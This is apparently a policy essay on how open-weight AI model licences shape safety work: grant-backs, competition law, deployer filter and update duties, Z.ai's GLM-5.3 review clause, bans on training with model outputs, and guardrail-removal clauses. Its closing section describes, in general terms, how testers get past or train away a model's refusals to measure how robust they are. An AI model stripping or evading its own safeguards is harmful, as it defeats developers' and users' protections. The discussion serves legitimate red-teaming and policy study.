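Companies also have a practical reason to contribute, which is that it can reduce their maintenance work. If a company fixes a bug in its own copy of Linux and keeps the fix private, it may have to adapt and retest the fix each time the main project changes. If the main project accepts the fix, its maintainers share that work. In the terms of the worked example, the money the company saves by contributing can outweigh d.

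Sharing a safety fine-tune doesn't save B the same work. A cannot merge B's altered weights into its next model as it would a few lines of code, so B must fine-tune again when that model appears. B's refusal examples are more like a software fix, because if A trained on them, its next model might refuse the same requests from the start and B would have less work. This gives B a reason to contribute its safety data voluntarily, even though share-alike licences for models often don't cover training data.

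### CAMBIA's BiOS licences

The closest precedent for sharing safety information by licence comes from plant biotechnology. In the mid-2000s, CAMBIA, a non-profit research institute in Australia, introduced its BiOS (Biological Open Source) licences for research tools such as methods for transferring genes into plants. Licensees agreed to share biosafety information and to make their improvements to the tools available to other licensees on the same terms. They could still sell the products they developed with the tools.

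A licence that separated tools from products, as CAMBIA's did, would require B to share improvements to a refusal dataset but let it keep its homework helper private. Rivals would then learn less about what made B's product attractive, which would lower d and make B more likely to keep building. The separation would be harder to make for a fine-tuned model, because the same weights can contain both the refusal training and the skills that B sells.

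BiOS licensees also had to share biosafety information, whereas ordinary copyleft gives recipients the improved program but may leave them unaware of a test that went badly. An equivalent term for AI could require B to share its safety test results along with the model. B would have to promise this in a contract, as BiOS licensees did.

None of this shows that BiOS worked. Judging that would require knowing how many organisations signed and how many improvements and how much biosafety data they then shared. Without those figures, BiOS is a useful model for drafting a clause, but it isn't evidence that such a clause leads signatories to pool knowledge.

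### Why competition law distrusts exclusive grant-backs

EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless their benefits outweigh the harm. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026) exempts a category of technology licences in advance, because checking each one would be slow. It took effect on 1 May 2026 and runs until 30 April 2038. Competing firms qualify if together they hold no more than 20% of each relevant market, and non-competing firms qualify if neither holds more than 30%.

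Exclusive grant-backs do not get this automatic exemption. They include any term that requires the licensee to transfer its rights in an improvement to the licensor, or to give the licensor an exclusive licence. The law firm Steptoe notes that this exclusion and the market share limits carry over from the previous rules. An exclusive grant-back may still be legal, but it needs an individual assessment. The rest of the agreement can keep its exemption.

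The European Commission's accompanying guidelines give much the same reason as Choi's model: a licensee that cannot exploit its own improvement has less incentive to make one. They describe this danger as greater when the licensor has a strong market position, because licensees are then an important source of future competition. It is also greater when a few licensors control the available technologies and all impose the same clause. Paying the licensee for the improvement makes this loss of incentive less likely.

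Non-exclusive grant-backs keep the exemption, even when only the licensee has to share. The guidelines say that such a clause may help to spread technology, because the licensor can pass improvements on to its other licensees. They call a term that allows this a "feed-on" clause, under which A could receive B's safer model and pass it on to C. The guidelines add that licensees are more likely to benefit if they know from the start that they will all be on an equal footing.

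However, more sharing does not always help competition. According to the guidelines, if two competitors must exchange all their improvements, neither may be able to gain a lead over the other. This is B's problem in the worked example. The concern matters less for safety than for most technology, because the public gains little from one company having a lasting lead in preventing its chatbot from helping people make weapons. It still matters where companies fund the work because they hope to gain that lead. The regulation's exemption does not cover technology pools, so developers who pooled safety patents and licensed them out would need a separate assessment.

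The regulation may not cover many open-weight licences. It applies to agreements between two businesses that let the licensee produce goods or services, so it is a poor fit for a licence limited to non-commercial research. It also covers only certain rights, including patents, software copyright and know-how. Published weights do not count as know-how because they are not secret. If copyright does not protect weights either, a licence that covers weights alone might fall outside the exemption. Any restriction of competition would then need an individual assessment under the general law.

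B keeps its rights in the derivative under NVIDIA's non-commercial grant-back, so the grant-back is not formally exclusive. But only NVIDIA may use the derivative commercially, so the clause has some of the same effect on B's incentives as an exclusive grant-back. NVIDIA could reply that B had no commercial rights in the original model to lose.

### Weights are harder to define and police than patents

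People do less when others get the reward, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to AI because it doesn't depend on anything specific to patents. It should apply most strongly to mitigations that a developer sells, such as a commercial classifier, and least to work by universities or publicly funded testers, who gain recognition by publishing and usually have no market advantage to protect.

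The effect of these terms in other fields is unlikely to be the same size for open-weight models. Patents are listed in a public register with numbered claims that define each invention, and a grant-back can identify later patents in the same way. In software, an investigator can often find copied code by comparing two programs. There is no equally settled test for whether one model derives from another, and a licensor would have little chance of finding a safeguard that a licensee keeps on its own servers.

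Weak enforcement makes B less likely to share its mitigation, but also less reluctant to build it. Suppose B expects to have to share the mitigation only one time in five under share-alike, and faces no penalty for hiding it. Its expected loss falls from 5d to d, so it will build the mitigation as long as d is below 4, rather than 0.8. But its rivals' expected gain falls from 30 to 6, so on average the share-alike licence delivers no more than a grant-back to A alone.

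Not all developers would respond this way. A large company with cautious lawyers might comply fully or avoid the model, while a small developer might never read the terms. The duty would then fall mainly on the developers most willing to follow rules, who may also be the most likely to invest in safety.

The patent evidence applies least well to red-team findings. B may hesitate to share a newly discovered attack because the report would embarrass it, expose it to a lawsuit or help attackers before a fix is ready. Those harms can outweigh any loss of competitive advantage, and the studies of grant-backs and patent pools did not measure them.

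## Can a licence make deployers add safeguards, update them or submit to a review?

Even if a licence cannot make B share its safeguard, it might make C use one. If A's terms required every deployer (anyone who puts the model to use) to run a filter, C's homework helper would be safer even if C had never heard of B. Developers have tried several terms of this kind. The mildest require deployers to pass on a list of forbidden uses. The most demanding, introduced in August 2026, requires some of the world's largest companies to pass a security review by the model's developer before using the model commercially.

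### Passing on forbidden uses

The licences for BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion are Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). Anyone who releases a derivative of a RAIL-licensed model may choose new terms, but those terms must include at least the original restrictions on use, a requirement known as flow-down.

Such a clause can apply widely. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* that ByteDance applied in 2024 to its models based on Stable Diffusion treats a hosted service as distribution. It also treats a model as a derivative if someone trained it on the original's outputs to make it perform similarly. If C trained its own model this way on the answers of B's safer version, the restrictions would apply to C's model even if C only sold access to it. C would probably have no such obligations under the GPL.

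However, C would inherit only the list of restrictions. It could copy them into its terms of service and never install a filter. Unless the licence also had a guardrail clause, someone could remove B's refusal training and pass on the weakened model under the same restrictions.

The tools for writing these licences also focus on restricting use. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that let developers assemble a RAIL licence from 10 mandatory restrictions and 15 optional ones. In 14 months, people used it to create 308 licences. They most often chose restrictions on deception, breaking the law and malware, and least often chose those on death or bodily harm.

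A developer whose licence forbids making malware still has to find out whether anyone is using the model to make it. McDuff and colleagues note that automated scanners can help find licensed code but are less able to show how people use it. They suggest that developers may respond by reducing the model's abilities in dangerous areas. This seems a better use of effort than writing a longer list of forbidden uses, because it also affects people who never read the licence, at least until someone restores the abilities by fine-tuning.

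RAIL-style terms may also have passed their peak. An earlier study that McDuff and colleagues cite found that the share of models using these terms rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. McDuff and colleagues later found a share of 12.1%, although the two studies may have counted differently. Google has since joined Meta in switching to Apache 2.0, as Brand and Lambert report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026).

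### A duty to update

The original Stable Diffusion licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, forbids certain uses and also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. This is similar to a duty to install security patches.

The Stable Diffusion clause addresses the problem that nobody otherwise has to adopt a safer version. Suppose developer A discovers that a short string of nonsense characters makes version 1.0 ignore its refusal training, and fixes this in version 1.1. Deployer C could keep running version 1.0 for years under the MIT licence, but under the Stable Diffusion clause it would at least have to try to switch.

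How hard C would have to try is unclear. A software patch often changes only a few lines of a program, but new weights may slightly change every answer the model gives. C would have to test its homework helper again and repeat any fine-tuning. A hospital that had spent six months checking version 1.0 could reasonably object to having to switch within a week.

A's newest version may also not be the safest model available. If B had fine-tuned version 1.0 to refuse more reliably, B's model might be safer for C to use than A's version 1.1. The clause covers only the licensor's own releases, so it gives C no reason to look for B's model. It therefore helps spread A's mitigations and could displace B's.

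Read strictly, the duty would also hinder testers, who need old versions to reproduce an attack or check whether a fix worked. It would also pressure users to accept changes unrelated to safety, such as the loss of a skill they depend on. A narrower clause could avoid most of these problems by applying only to releases that A labelled as safety fixes, allowing a fixed period for testing, exempting research, and accepting a derivative that fixed the same flaw. A would still struggle to find out who was running the old version.

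### Duties to run filters

xAI attached a severe penalty to the Grok 2 licence's duty to take safety measures. A breach ends the licence at once, and the deployer must then delete every copy of the model and its derivatives. Anyone who distributes the model must include the agreement, so the duty travels with it.

The licence requires the measures to be "appropriate" and to suit the deployer's use, but it sets no test that a filter has to pass, so C could block a list of 50 rude words and claim to have complied. A pupil harmed by C's product could not sue C for breaking the licence, because it gives no rights to third parties. Only xAI could enforce this requirement, and it would first have to learn that C's filter was poor.

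An early version of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, which covers an image generator, imposes a narrower duty. The duty applies to "high-risk" uses, in which a fault in the model could lead to serious injury, discrimination, a breach of privacy or severe damage. Anyone who chooses such a use must design procedures that keep people and property reasonably safe even if the model fails.

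This duty covers very little that the licence doesn't already prohibit. The licence permits only non-commercial use, which it defines to exclude any use that directly affects end users. Most projects that could injure someone would therefore breach the licence even if they had good safety procedures. The duty also appears in the section that limits Black Forest Labs' liability, next to a promise by users to cover the company's legal costs. xAI likewise caps its liability at $100. Both duties seem meant more to settle who pays after an accident than to prevent one.

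There is good reason to let deployers choose their own filters, since one that suits a homework helper could get in the way of a security team. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a breach of its systems after the guardrails on leading US models declined to help. A licence that required every deployer to run the same strict filter would have taken away that option. A more useful licence would let deployers choose their filter but require them to publish which one they run and how often it errs, so that other deployers could copy the filters that work.

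### The GLM-5.3 licence

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is the Chinese company that developed GLM-5.2. It launched the model's successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, and all its gains come from further training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". In Z.ai's own tests, the score for finding known vulnerabilities rose only from 77.2% to 84.5%. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

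Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks. It used the time to evaluate the model's safety with selected security partners, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The weights came out in late August with a new licence. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 and earlier models under MIT. The Italian IT firm noze, in noze's *GLM-5.3*, describes the new text as almost identical to MIT apart from one added condition, which applies to a company that meets two tests:

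- It runs a "Model as a Service" business. This means that it gives other people access to run or fine-tune a model, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data.
- Its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months.

Such a company must pass Z.ai's security review before using GLM-5.3 or a derivative "for any commercial purpose". The definition of Model as a Service excludes products that build the model into particular features for end users, and businesses that merely forward requests to a model on someone else's servers. The invented companies below show how this works.

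| Company | Group revenue | What it does | Needs a review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | Rents out GLM-5.3 | No |
| Carmaker | $80 billion | Builds GLM-5.3 into a voice assistant | No |
| Online marketplace | $20 billion | Only forwards requests to another company's servers | No |
| Cloud company | $80 billion | Rents out GLM-5.3 | Yes |
| Cloud company | $80 billion | Rents out other models and uses GLM-5.3 in a shopping assistant | Probably |

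The last case is less certain. Whether the clause applies depends on what kind of business the company runs, and a company that meets both tests must undergo the review before any commercial use. Read literally, the clause would require a large cloud company to get Z.ai's approval even for a product that a carmaker could launch without approval.

It can also be unclear whether a company meets the threshold because, as Brand and Lambert point out, the licence never defines "affiliates". The Chinese version uses a term for related parties that Chinese law does define. A start-up partly owned by a large company might not know whether it must count that company's revenue.

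Because the review clause covers derivatives, it could slow the spread of a mitigation. Suppose a developer fine-tunes GLM-5.3 to refuse requests for attack code. A start-up could sell access to the new version the same day, but a large cloud company that had not passed the review would have to do so first, even though the new version would be safer than the original. Few people have made such versions so far, and the model's Hugging Face page lists three fine-tunes and 37 compressed copies.

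None of this applies to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released under the ordinary MIT licence. A cloud company of any size can rent out Flash without asking Z.ai. According to noze, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times by 2 September, compared with 94,403 times for the full model.

### A safety check or a commercial gate?

The review could be a sensible safety measure. A large cloud company might offer GLM-5.3 to thousands of customers, some of whom will try to use it for hacking. Z.ai could influence far more use by checking how that company spots and suspends those customers than by writing to small deployers one at a time. The definition also targets businesses whose customers control the inputs or training data, who have the most scope to misuse the model. Z.ai changed the licence with the release it had delayed over the model's hacking ability, which suggests that its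 concern about safety was real.

But the threshold is based on revenue, which is a poor guide to risk. The largest cloud companies probably have better security teams than most of their smaller rivals. The licence doesn't require a review of a host that has revenue of $50 million and nobody watching for abuse. It also doesn't require one of a criminal group that downloads the weights, although no licence would stop such a group.

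The exclusion for forwarding requests may let some large companies avoid the review as well. Microsoft Foundry's *FW-GLM-5.3* offers the model to Microsoft's customers but lists it as a non-Microsoft product that runs on servers belonging to another company, Fireworks. If Fireworks falls below the threshold, perhaps neither company needs a review. Microsoft also rents out other models, which could bring it under the clause, but it could argue that only Fireworks is using the software. Either way, a customer who wanted to misuse GLM-5.3 could do as much harm through Foundry as through a cloud company that had passed the review.

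The commercial reading starts from Z.ai's need for money. It lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 on revenue of 954 million yuan, according to *智譜GLM-5.3在亞馬遜上架 開啟海外收入分成合作模式*, an article by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News). Z.ai had said it planned to earn more by sharing revenue with overseas cloud companies. On 6 October, Amazon Web Services (AWS) added GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and agreed to pay Z.ai a share of revenue that depends on use. Z.ai has a similar deal with Alibaba's cloud business and an agreement in principle with Huawei's.

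Under the MIT licence, Z.ai would have had little bargaining power. AWS put an earlier model on Bedrock in March (AWS, *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026) without needing permission, because that model had an MIT licence. With GLM-5.3, a company of Amazon's size needs Z.ai's approval, and the licence requires only that Z.ai determine the scope and method of its review "reasonably". A cloud company in a hurry to offer the model would have good reason to agree to a payment.

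This doesn't prove that Z.ai designed the review to extract payments. Z.ai could have directly required a commercial agreement, as other Chinese developers do. Brand and Lambert report that Kimi K3's licence requires one from companies that sell inference or fine-tuning, and that MiniMax M3's requires one above a revenue threshold. AWS might also have agreed to share revenue in return for technical help or early access to later models.

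The commercial reading explains more of the clause. It accounts for the revenue threshold and the exemption for small hosts, neither of which makes much sense as a way to prevent hacking. The safety reading better explains why Z.ai chose a security review over a fee. Z.ai could easily have both motives, and a review meant as commercial leverage could still uncover a real weakness. If Z.ai published its criteria or turned away a cloud company that was willing to pay, that would be strong evidence for the safety reading.

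There is no public sign that a review has taken place. AWS's list of models, *Z.AI*, includes GLM-5.3 but does not mention a review, and neither does the Taiwanese report of the deal. AWS may have passed a review privately. Z.ai owns the model, so it could also have given AWS a separate licence that replaced the public one.

### Who learns from the review?

A serious review would produce information that other deployers could use. It might show how a cloud company recognises a customer who is automating attacks, or what happens when someone fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals. The clause does not require Z.ai to publish any of this, or even to say who has passed. The original developer would learn from the deployer, much as under a grant-back, but C would benefit only if Z.ai turned what it learned into public advice or required the next cloud company to adopt the same methods. Cloud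 companies would probably insist on confidentiality because they compete with one another.

Government testers have shared more without relying on licence terms. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at the time. In July, US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. DeepLearning.AI reports that the model never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. Any deployer can use these results to decide how closely to watch its customers. But the results cover the models, not the companies that host them, so a published review of a host would add new information.

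Z.ai has been more open about flaws in other people's software. It keeps a public register of vulnerabilities its models have found, including some in the Linux kernel. When noze read the register on 18 August, it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, with 1,097 findings rated critical or high. Only 53, about 2%, were public. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai was keeping the rest under embargo while it notified the projects, and that experts had reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. Outsiders cannot check most of these figures until the embargo ends. Z.ai has also offered open-source maintainers scans of their code by a GLM model.

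The register covers bugs in ordinary programs, not red-team findings about GLM-5.3, and no licence term requires Z.ai to maintain it. But its method would suit the security review. Z.ai could announce that a cloud company had passed and how many weaknesses the review had found, give the company the details so it could fix them, and publish the details afterwards for other hosts.

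## May a safeguard built with one model be used to protect another?

Building a safeguard often takes several models. To train a classifier to recognise dangerous answers, for example, a developer needs thousands of harmful answers, thousands of refusals to contrast with them, and a label for each. A model with thorough safety training won't readily write the harmful answers, while a model without it writes too few refusals. The developer may therefore need models from different companies, and each model's licence can limit how its output is used.

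*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA researchers built a safety dataset using other companies' models. They gave prompts from existing datasets to Mistral 7B, an early open-weight model that complied with many of the harmful ones, and then had Google's Gemma 2 write 5,200 refusals. Human annotators marked whole conversations as safe or unsafe, so a conversation could be marked unsafe because of the request, even if the model had refused it. To label the responses separately, the researchers had three models, two from Mistral and one from Google, vote on whether each response was harmful. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on the dataset to produce a classifier.

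A company with its own models can use their outputs to train a safeguard without asking anyone's permission. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card*, Meta used in-house Llama models to generate the answers for that classifier's training data, and either people or Llama 3.1 405B labelled the examples. Limits on the use of outputs therefore matter most to universities and smaller developers, who depend on other people's models.

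### Meta's licences: from a ban to a naming duty

A model-improvement ban forbids using a model or its outputs to improve other developers' models. Meta included one in the Llama 2 licence in 2023. Users could not use Llama 2 or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 and its derivatives. The Llama 3 licence had the same clause, with Llama 3 as the exception.

Read literally, the ban covered a lot of safety work. B could not have used Llama 2 to write refusals and then trained a Mistral model on them. The ban might also have stopped a tester from using Llama 2 to invent attacks on another model so that its developer could fix the flaws. Even Llama 3 counted as an "other" model under the Llama 2 licence, so an outside developer could not have used Llama 2's refusals to make Llama 3 safer.

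The clause mentioned only large language models, so it seemed to leave B free to train a small classifier that was not an LLM. But Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* interprets the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences more broadly, as restricting the training of any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". The FAQ is not part of the licence, but a cautious company would probably follow it. Meta invites researchers and others whose intended use is prohibited to write in, and considers their requests case by case.

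*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two texts, shows that Meta deleted the ban from the Llama 3.1 licence in July 2024 and extended a naming duty in its place. Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" an AI model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The Llama 4 licence has the same duty. In the FAQ, Meta gives the example of a developer who uses Llama 3.1 to write a synthetic dataset, trains a new model on it and calls the result "Llama Xxxx". The developer doesn't also have to display "Built with Llama", because the new model may contain no part of Llama.

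This is a large improvement for safety work, since B may now use Llama's refusals to train any model. But the naming duty applies however little of Llama's output is used. If Alibaba added 5,000 refusals written by Llama 4 to a Qwen model's vast training data, it would have to put a competitor's brand in front of its own, so it would probably use another model or pay people to write the refusals. A university publishing a small classifier has much less reason to mind. The duty has still annoyed some users. *llama3.1 license restrictions*, a post on Hugging Face, complains that Meta kept it after heated discussion of the Llama 3 terms.

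Meta's change doesn't help people who have data from Llama 2 or Llama 3, which keep their old terms. Some developers may not know about the change. In 2026, TechTarget still described the Llama licence as prohibiting the training of competing models, without mentioning that Meta had dropped the ban two years earlier. A company that relied on this description might reject data it could lawfully use. Meta's newer Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, which contains neither the ban nor a naming duty.

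### NVIDIA's ban

NVIDIA's Community Model License (2025) imposes a wider ban. Users may not use the company's models, their derivatives or any outputs to "develop or improve any other AI models" unless NVIDIA approves in writing, which can be by email. The ban plainly covers classifiers, unlike the text of Meta's old clause.

The exceptions make it easier to copy a safety classifier than to use it to protect a different kind of model. The ban doesn't apply to derivatives, which NVIDIA defines to include a model trained on another's outputs so that it performs similarly. Suppose B runs an NVIDIA safety classifier over 100,000 prompts and collects the labels. B can use them to train a classifier that imitates NVIDIA's without approval, because the result is a derivative. But B needs approval to use the same labels to teach C's chat model which requests to refuse, because the chat model doesn't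 perform like a classifier and so counts as another AI model.

So B may copy the safeguard freely but needs permission to use it to make a different model safer. This makes commercial sense for NVIDIA because its terms still govern the copy. Those terms generally require anyone using a derivative in production to run it on NVIDIA's own software, which comes with a subscription. NVIDIA could not impose that requirement on users of C's chat model.

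### What can a developer do with Llama Guard?

Llama Guard 4, Meta's latest safety classifier, has 12 billion parameters and is released under the Llama 4 licence. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page on Hugging Face showed 154,991 downloads in a month. Before downloading it, users must accept the licence and give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation.

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as designed to work with Llama 4 models, but the licence doesn't limit it to them. The classifier also works with text from any source. For example, Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documents a tool that runs Llama Guard 3 and takes only the user's prompt and, optionally, the assistant's answer. Developer C could therefore use Llama Guard 4 to screen a homework helper based on Qwen, but would have to meet Meta's usual conditions, including a "Built with Llama" notice. C probably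 wouldn't have to rename the Qwen model, because a filter leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4 must ask for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. This limit was presumably meant for competitors that wanted to use Meta's chat models. When applied to a classifier, it hinders the companies that could use the classifier to protect the most people.

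C could also keep the labels that Llama Guard produces. The Llama 4 licence doesn't forbid publishing them, and doing so does not by itself trigger the naming duty. If C trains a model on the labels and distributes it, the model's name must begin with "Llama", but a model used only inside the company can have any name. It is less clear what happens if D downloads C's labels and trains on them, because D may never have accepted Meta's licence and Meta may have no copyright in the labels.

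The next table compares these uses under the three sets of terms, supposing that each applied to the same classifier.

| What C does | Llama 2 and 3 terms | Llama 3.1 and 4 terms | NVIDIA Community Model License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens another model's answers | Probably allowed | Allowed, with "Built with Llama" | Probably allowed, with limits on production use |
| Trains a similar classifier on the labels | Forbidden, on Meta's interpretation | Allowed, with "Llama" in the name | Allowed as a derivative |
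| Trains another chat model on the labels | Forbidden | Allowed, with "Llama" in the name | Needs written approval |

The same model can come with two of these sets of terms. NVIDIA also offers Llama Guard 4, and on its *llama-guard-4-12b* page it places use of the model under the Community Model License and lists Meta's licence only as "additional information". On that basis, a developer who got labels through NVIDIA would need approval to train a chat model on them, while one who downloaded the classifier from Meta would not. NVIDIA might not be able to enforce this, since it also states on the page that it neither owns nor developed the model. The simplest solution for C is to get the weights from Meta.

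### Does Meta's EU exclusion cover Llama Guard 4?

Llama Guard 4 can classify both text and images, which makes it a multimodal model (one that handles more than one kind of input). This creates a problem for European developers because, in the Llama 4 acceptable use policy, Meta withholds the right to use, modify or distribute "any multimodal models included in Llama 4" from people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion does not apply to end users of a product that contains such a model.

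Llama Guard 4 very probably falls under this exclusion. Meta describes the classifier as "natively multimodal", made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, and released it under the Llama 4 licence. The card for the earlier vision classifier states that EU developers get no rights in Llama 3.2's multimodal models. The Llama Guard 4 card has no such warning, and NVIDIA lists the model's deployment geography as "Global". Neither page grants the rights that Meta's policy withholds, though a developer in Berlin might reasonably conclude from either one that it could use the model.

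The exclusion depends on where the developer is based, not on where the users are. Meta explains in its FAQ that a company based outside the EU may sell products containing multimodal Llama models there, and may have staff in an EU office build them. A Californian company could therefore use Llama Guard 4 to protect pupils in Germany, but a Berlin start-up could not build the same product. The start-up could perhaps buy screening as a service from the Californian company.

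The start-up would lose little if it needed to screen only text. It could still use Llama Guard 3, whose 8-billion-parameter version handles text alone. Meta compared the two models on its own test set using F1, a score that rises as a classifier catches more harmful content and falls as it raises more false alarms. Llama Guard 4 scored 8 points higher than Llama Guard 3 in English but no higher on average across seven other languages, including French, German, Italian and Spanish. If the start-up needed to screen images, it would have to find a permissively licensed classifier or build its own, because the exclusion also covers Meta's earlier vision classifier.

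Meta does not seem to have had classifiers in mind when it wrote the exclusion. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes a spokesperson who gave the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" as the reason for withholding a general-purpose model that could process video, audio and images. Meta could have kept the exclusion for such models and added a sentence exempting Llama Guard.

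### How makers of safety datasets responded

Restrictions on outputs also affect datasets, sometimes through several models. Ghosh and colleagues compared their dataset, Aegis 2.0, with six others. Three of the six had examples for training a classifier, and the researchers considered all three unsuitable for commercial use:

- In WildGuardMix, GPT-4 generated 85% of the training examples.
- In ToxicChat, the answers came from Vicuna, a model trained on conversations from the website ShareGPT, whose licensing limits commercial use.
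- In BeaverTails, the answers came from Alpaca, a model trained on data that OpenAI's models had generated.

BeaverTails is two steps removed from OpenAI. It is doubtful whether OpenAI could enforce its terms against a company that only downloaded the dataset, but the company's lawyers may still advise against the risk. More permissive licences for open-weight models would not remove the restrictions, since OpenAI's models in these examples are closed, but they would give dataset makers alternatives to those models.

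A broader survey suggests that non-commercial terms are less common than this comparison implies. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) covers 144 open safety datasets, and only 15 of them (10.4%) have a licence that forbids commercial use. Another 15 had no stated licence in December 2024, and 81 (56%) use MIT or Apache 2.0.

The survey counts the licence attached to each dataset, including many datasets meant only for testing models, whereas Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA looked at how people had made the data. Even a dataset under the MIT licence can contain answers whose use is restricted, so the survey probably understates the problem. Ghosh and colleagues compared only a few well-known datasets and had an interest in showing that their own filled a gap.

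Aegis 2.0 is also the clearest documented case of licence terms changing how people did safety work. The researchers needed a model to judge whether answers were harmful. WildGuard, a classifier trained on WildGuardMix, could have done this, but they explain in a footnote that they used their three-model jury instead because of "licensing restrictions" on WildGuard. They don't identify the restriction, so this isn't evidence about model-improvement bans in particular.

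WildGuard still influenced the dataset, because Ghosh and colleagues tried different combinations of models and instructions and chose the jury whose labels best matched WildGuard's. It is unclear whether a ban like NVIDIA's would cover this. The researchers didn't train on WildGuard's labels, but they used them to develop the jury that produced the training data. A developer could easily think this was allowed and later discover that the licensor disagreed.

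The workaround doesn't seem to have made the classifier worse. In the researchers' own tests, it matched WildGuard on average across three test sets and beat Meta's Llama Guard 3, which started from a model of the same size and family. Building a new dataset also let the researchers include suicide and the sexual abuse of children in their categories. They had found too few examples about either in WildGuardMix. But NVIDIA could afford 12 annotators, who made 86,736 annotations, and a team to check their work. A small developer might have given up, and that decision would normally go unpublished.

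### Could a licence make an exception for safety?

Developers usually impose a model-improvement ban to stop rivals from copying their model. A rival that trains on a leading model's answers can acquire some of its abilities for far less than the original cost. Meta's motive in 2023 was probably similar. Nathan Lambert, then a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that he thought the company had done "competitive research" and wanted some control over who used Llama 2 and for what.

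Labels pose little risk of this kind. Llama Guard 4 marks a text as safe or as belonging to one or more of 14 categories of harm, so each label contains at most 14 bits of information. At that rate, 100,000 labels contain at most 175 kilobytes, which is less than many phone photos. The same number of 300-word answers would give a rival 30 million words from which to learn how the model writes, reasons and programs. Labels could help someone copy the classifier itself. A company that sells its classifier might object, but Meta gives Llama Guard away.

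Refusals are a harder case. A short refusal teaches a rival model almost nothing about writing code, but the refusals in Aegis 2.0 also explain risks, offer other kinds of help and steer the conversation towards safer topics. Developers also need to train on ordinary helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse too much. If a licence allowed any use "for safety", a rival developer could collect a million ordinary answers and claim to need them to prevent excessive refusals.

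A workable exception would therefore depend on the type of output rather than the developer's purpose. It could let anyone train any model on safety labels and on refusals of harmful requests, while the licence still banned training on ordinary answers, which B could get from a permissively licensed model. Some people would cheat, and the licensor would have trouble catching them, but it has the same trouble enforcing a complete ban.

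Such an exception would work better than asking for permission. NVIDIA's email approval may be adequate for a single project whose developer knows exactly what it wants to train. It suits a public dataset poorly, because B would need approval for every later user, including companies that neither B nor NVIDIA has heard of. NVIDIA may also not want to handle so many requests. TechTarget reports that NVIDIA is moving from its own licences to the permissive OpenMDW, and Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation thinks it wants a simple licence so that it doesn't have to answer enquiries from everyone who uses its models. Developers could use outputs from new models released under OpenMDW without a safety exception, but outputs from models under the older licences would still need one.

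## Do bans on removing guardrails deter red-teaming and safety research?

Before C relies on B's safer model, someone should try to break its safeguards, for instance by getting past them with prompts or by training the model until they stop working. Some licences have a guardrail clause that either bans this or ends the licence of anyone who does it. NVIDIA, Meta and Google have all used such a clause, with little or no exception for research.

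### Why would a researcher weaken a safeguard?

Refusal training can hide a dangerous ability without removing it. To learn whether a model could help someone write malware, a tester needs to see the answers it would normally refuse to give. Companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

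Testers also need to know how much tampering a safeguard can withstand. Suppose B claims that its model's refusals survive further training. A tester can check this by training copies of the model in ways likely to weaken the refusals, then counting how many dangerous requests each copy answers. B would need to run the same test while building the safeguard, and would probably remove the refusals from many early versions before finding one that kept them.

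Published weights suit red-teaming and safety research better than a hosted model does. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, explain that researchers often need the model both with and without its safety training, and a copy that doesn't change during the study. Companies rarely provide such access to hosted models. When a hosted model refuses a request, outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter.

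Companies have good reason to want their safeguards kept in place. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers train their models partly not to produce content that their use policies forbid. If someone removes this training from downloaded weights, only the written policy remains. Meta says in its FAQ that it cannot see the inputs or outputs of its downloaded models. A clause against removing guardrails at least gives the company grounds to act if it hears about a weakened model.

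### How NVIDIA's clause changed

NVIDIA's Open Model License of June 2024 had no guardrail clause. It prohibited illegal uses, such as illegal surveillance, but otherwise let users alter the model's safeguards.

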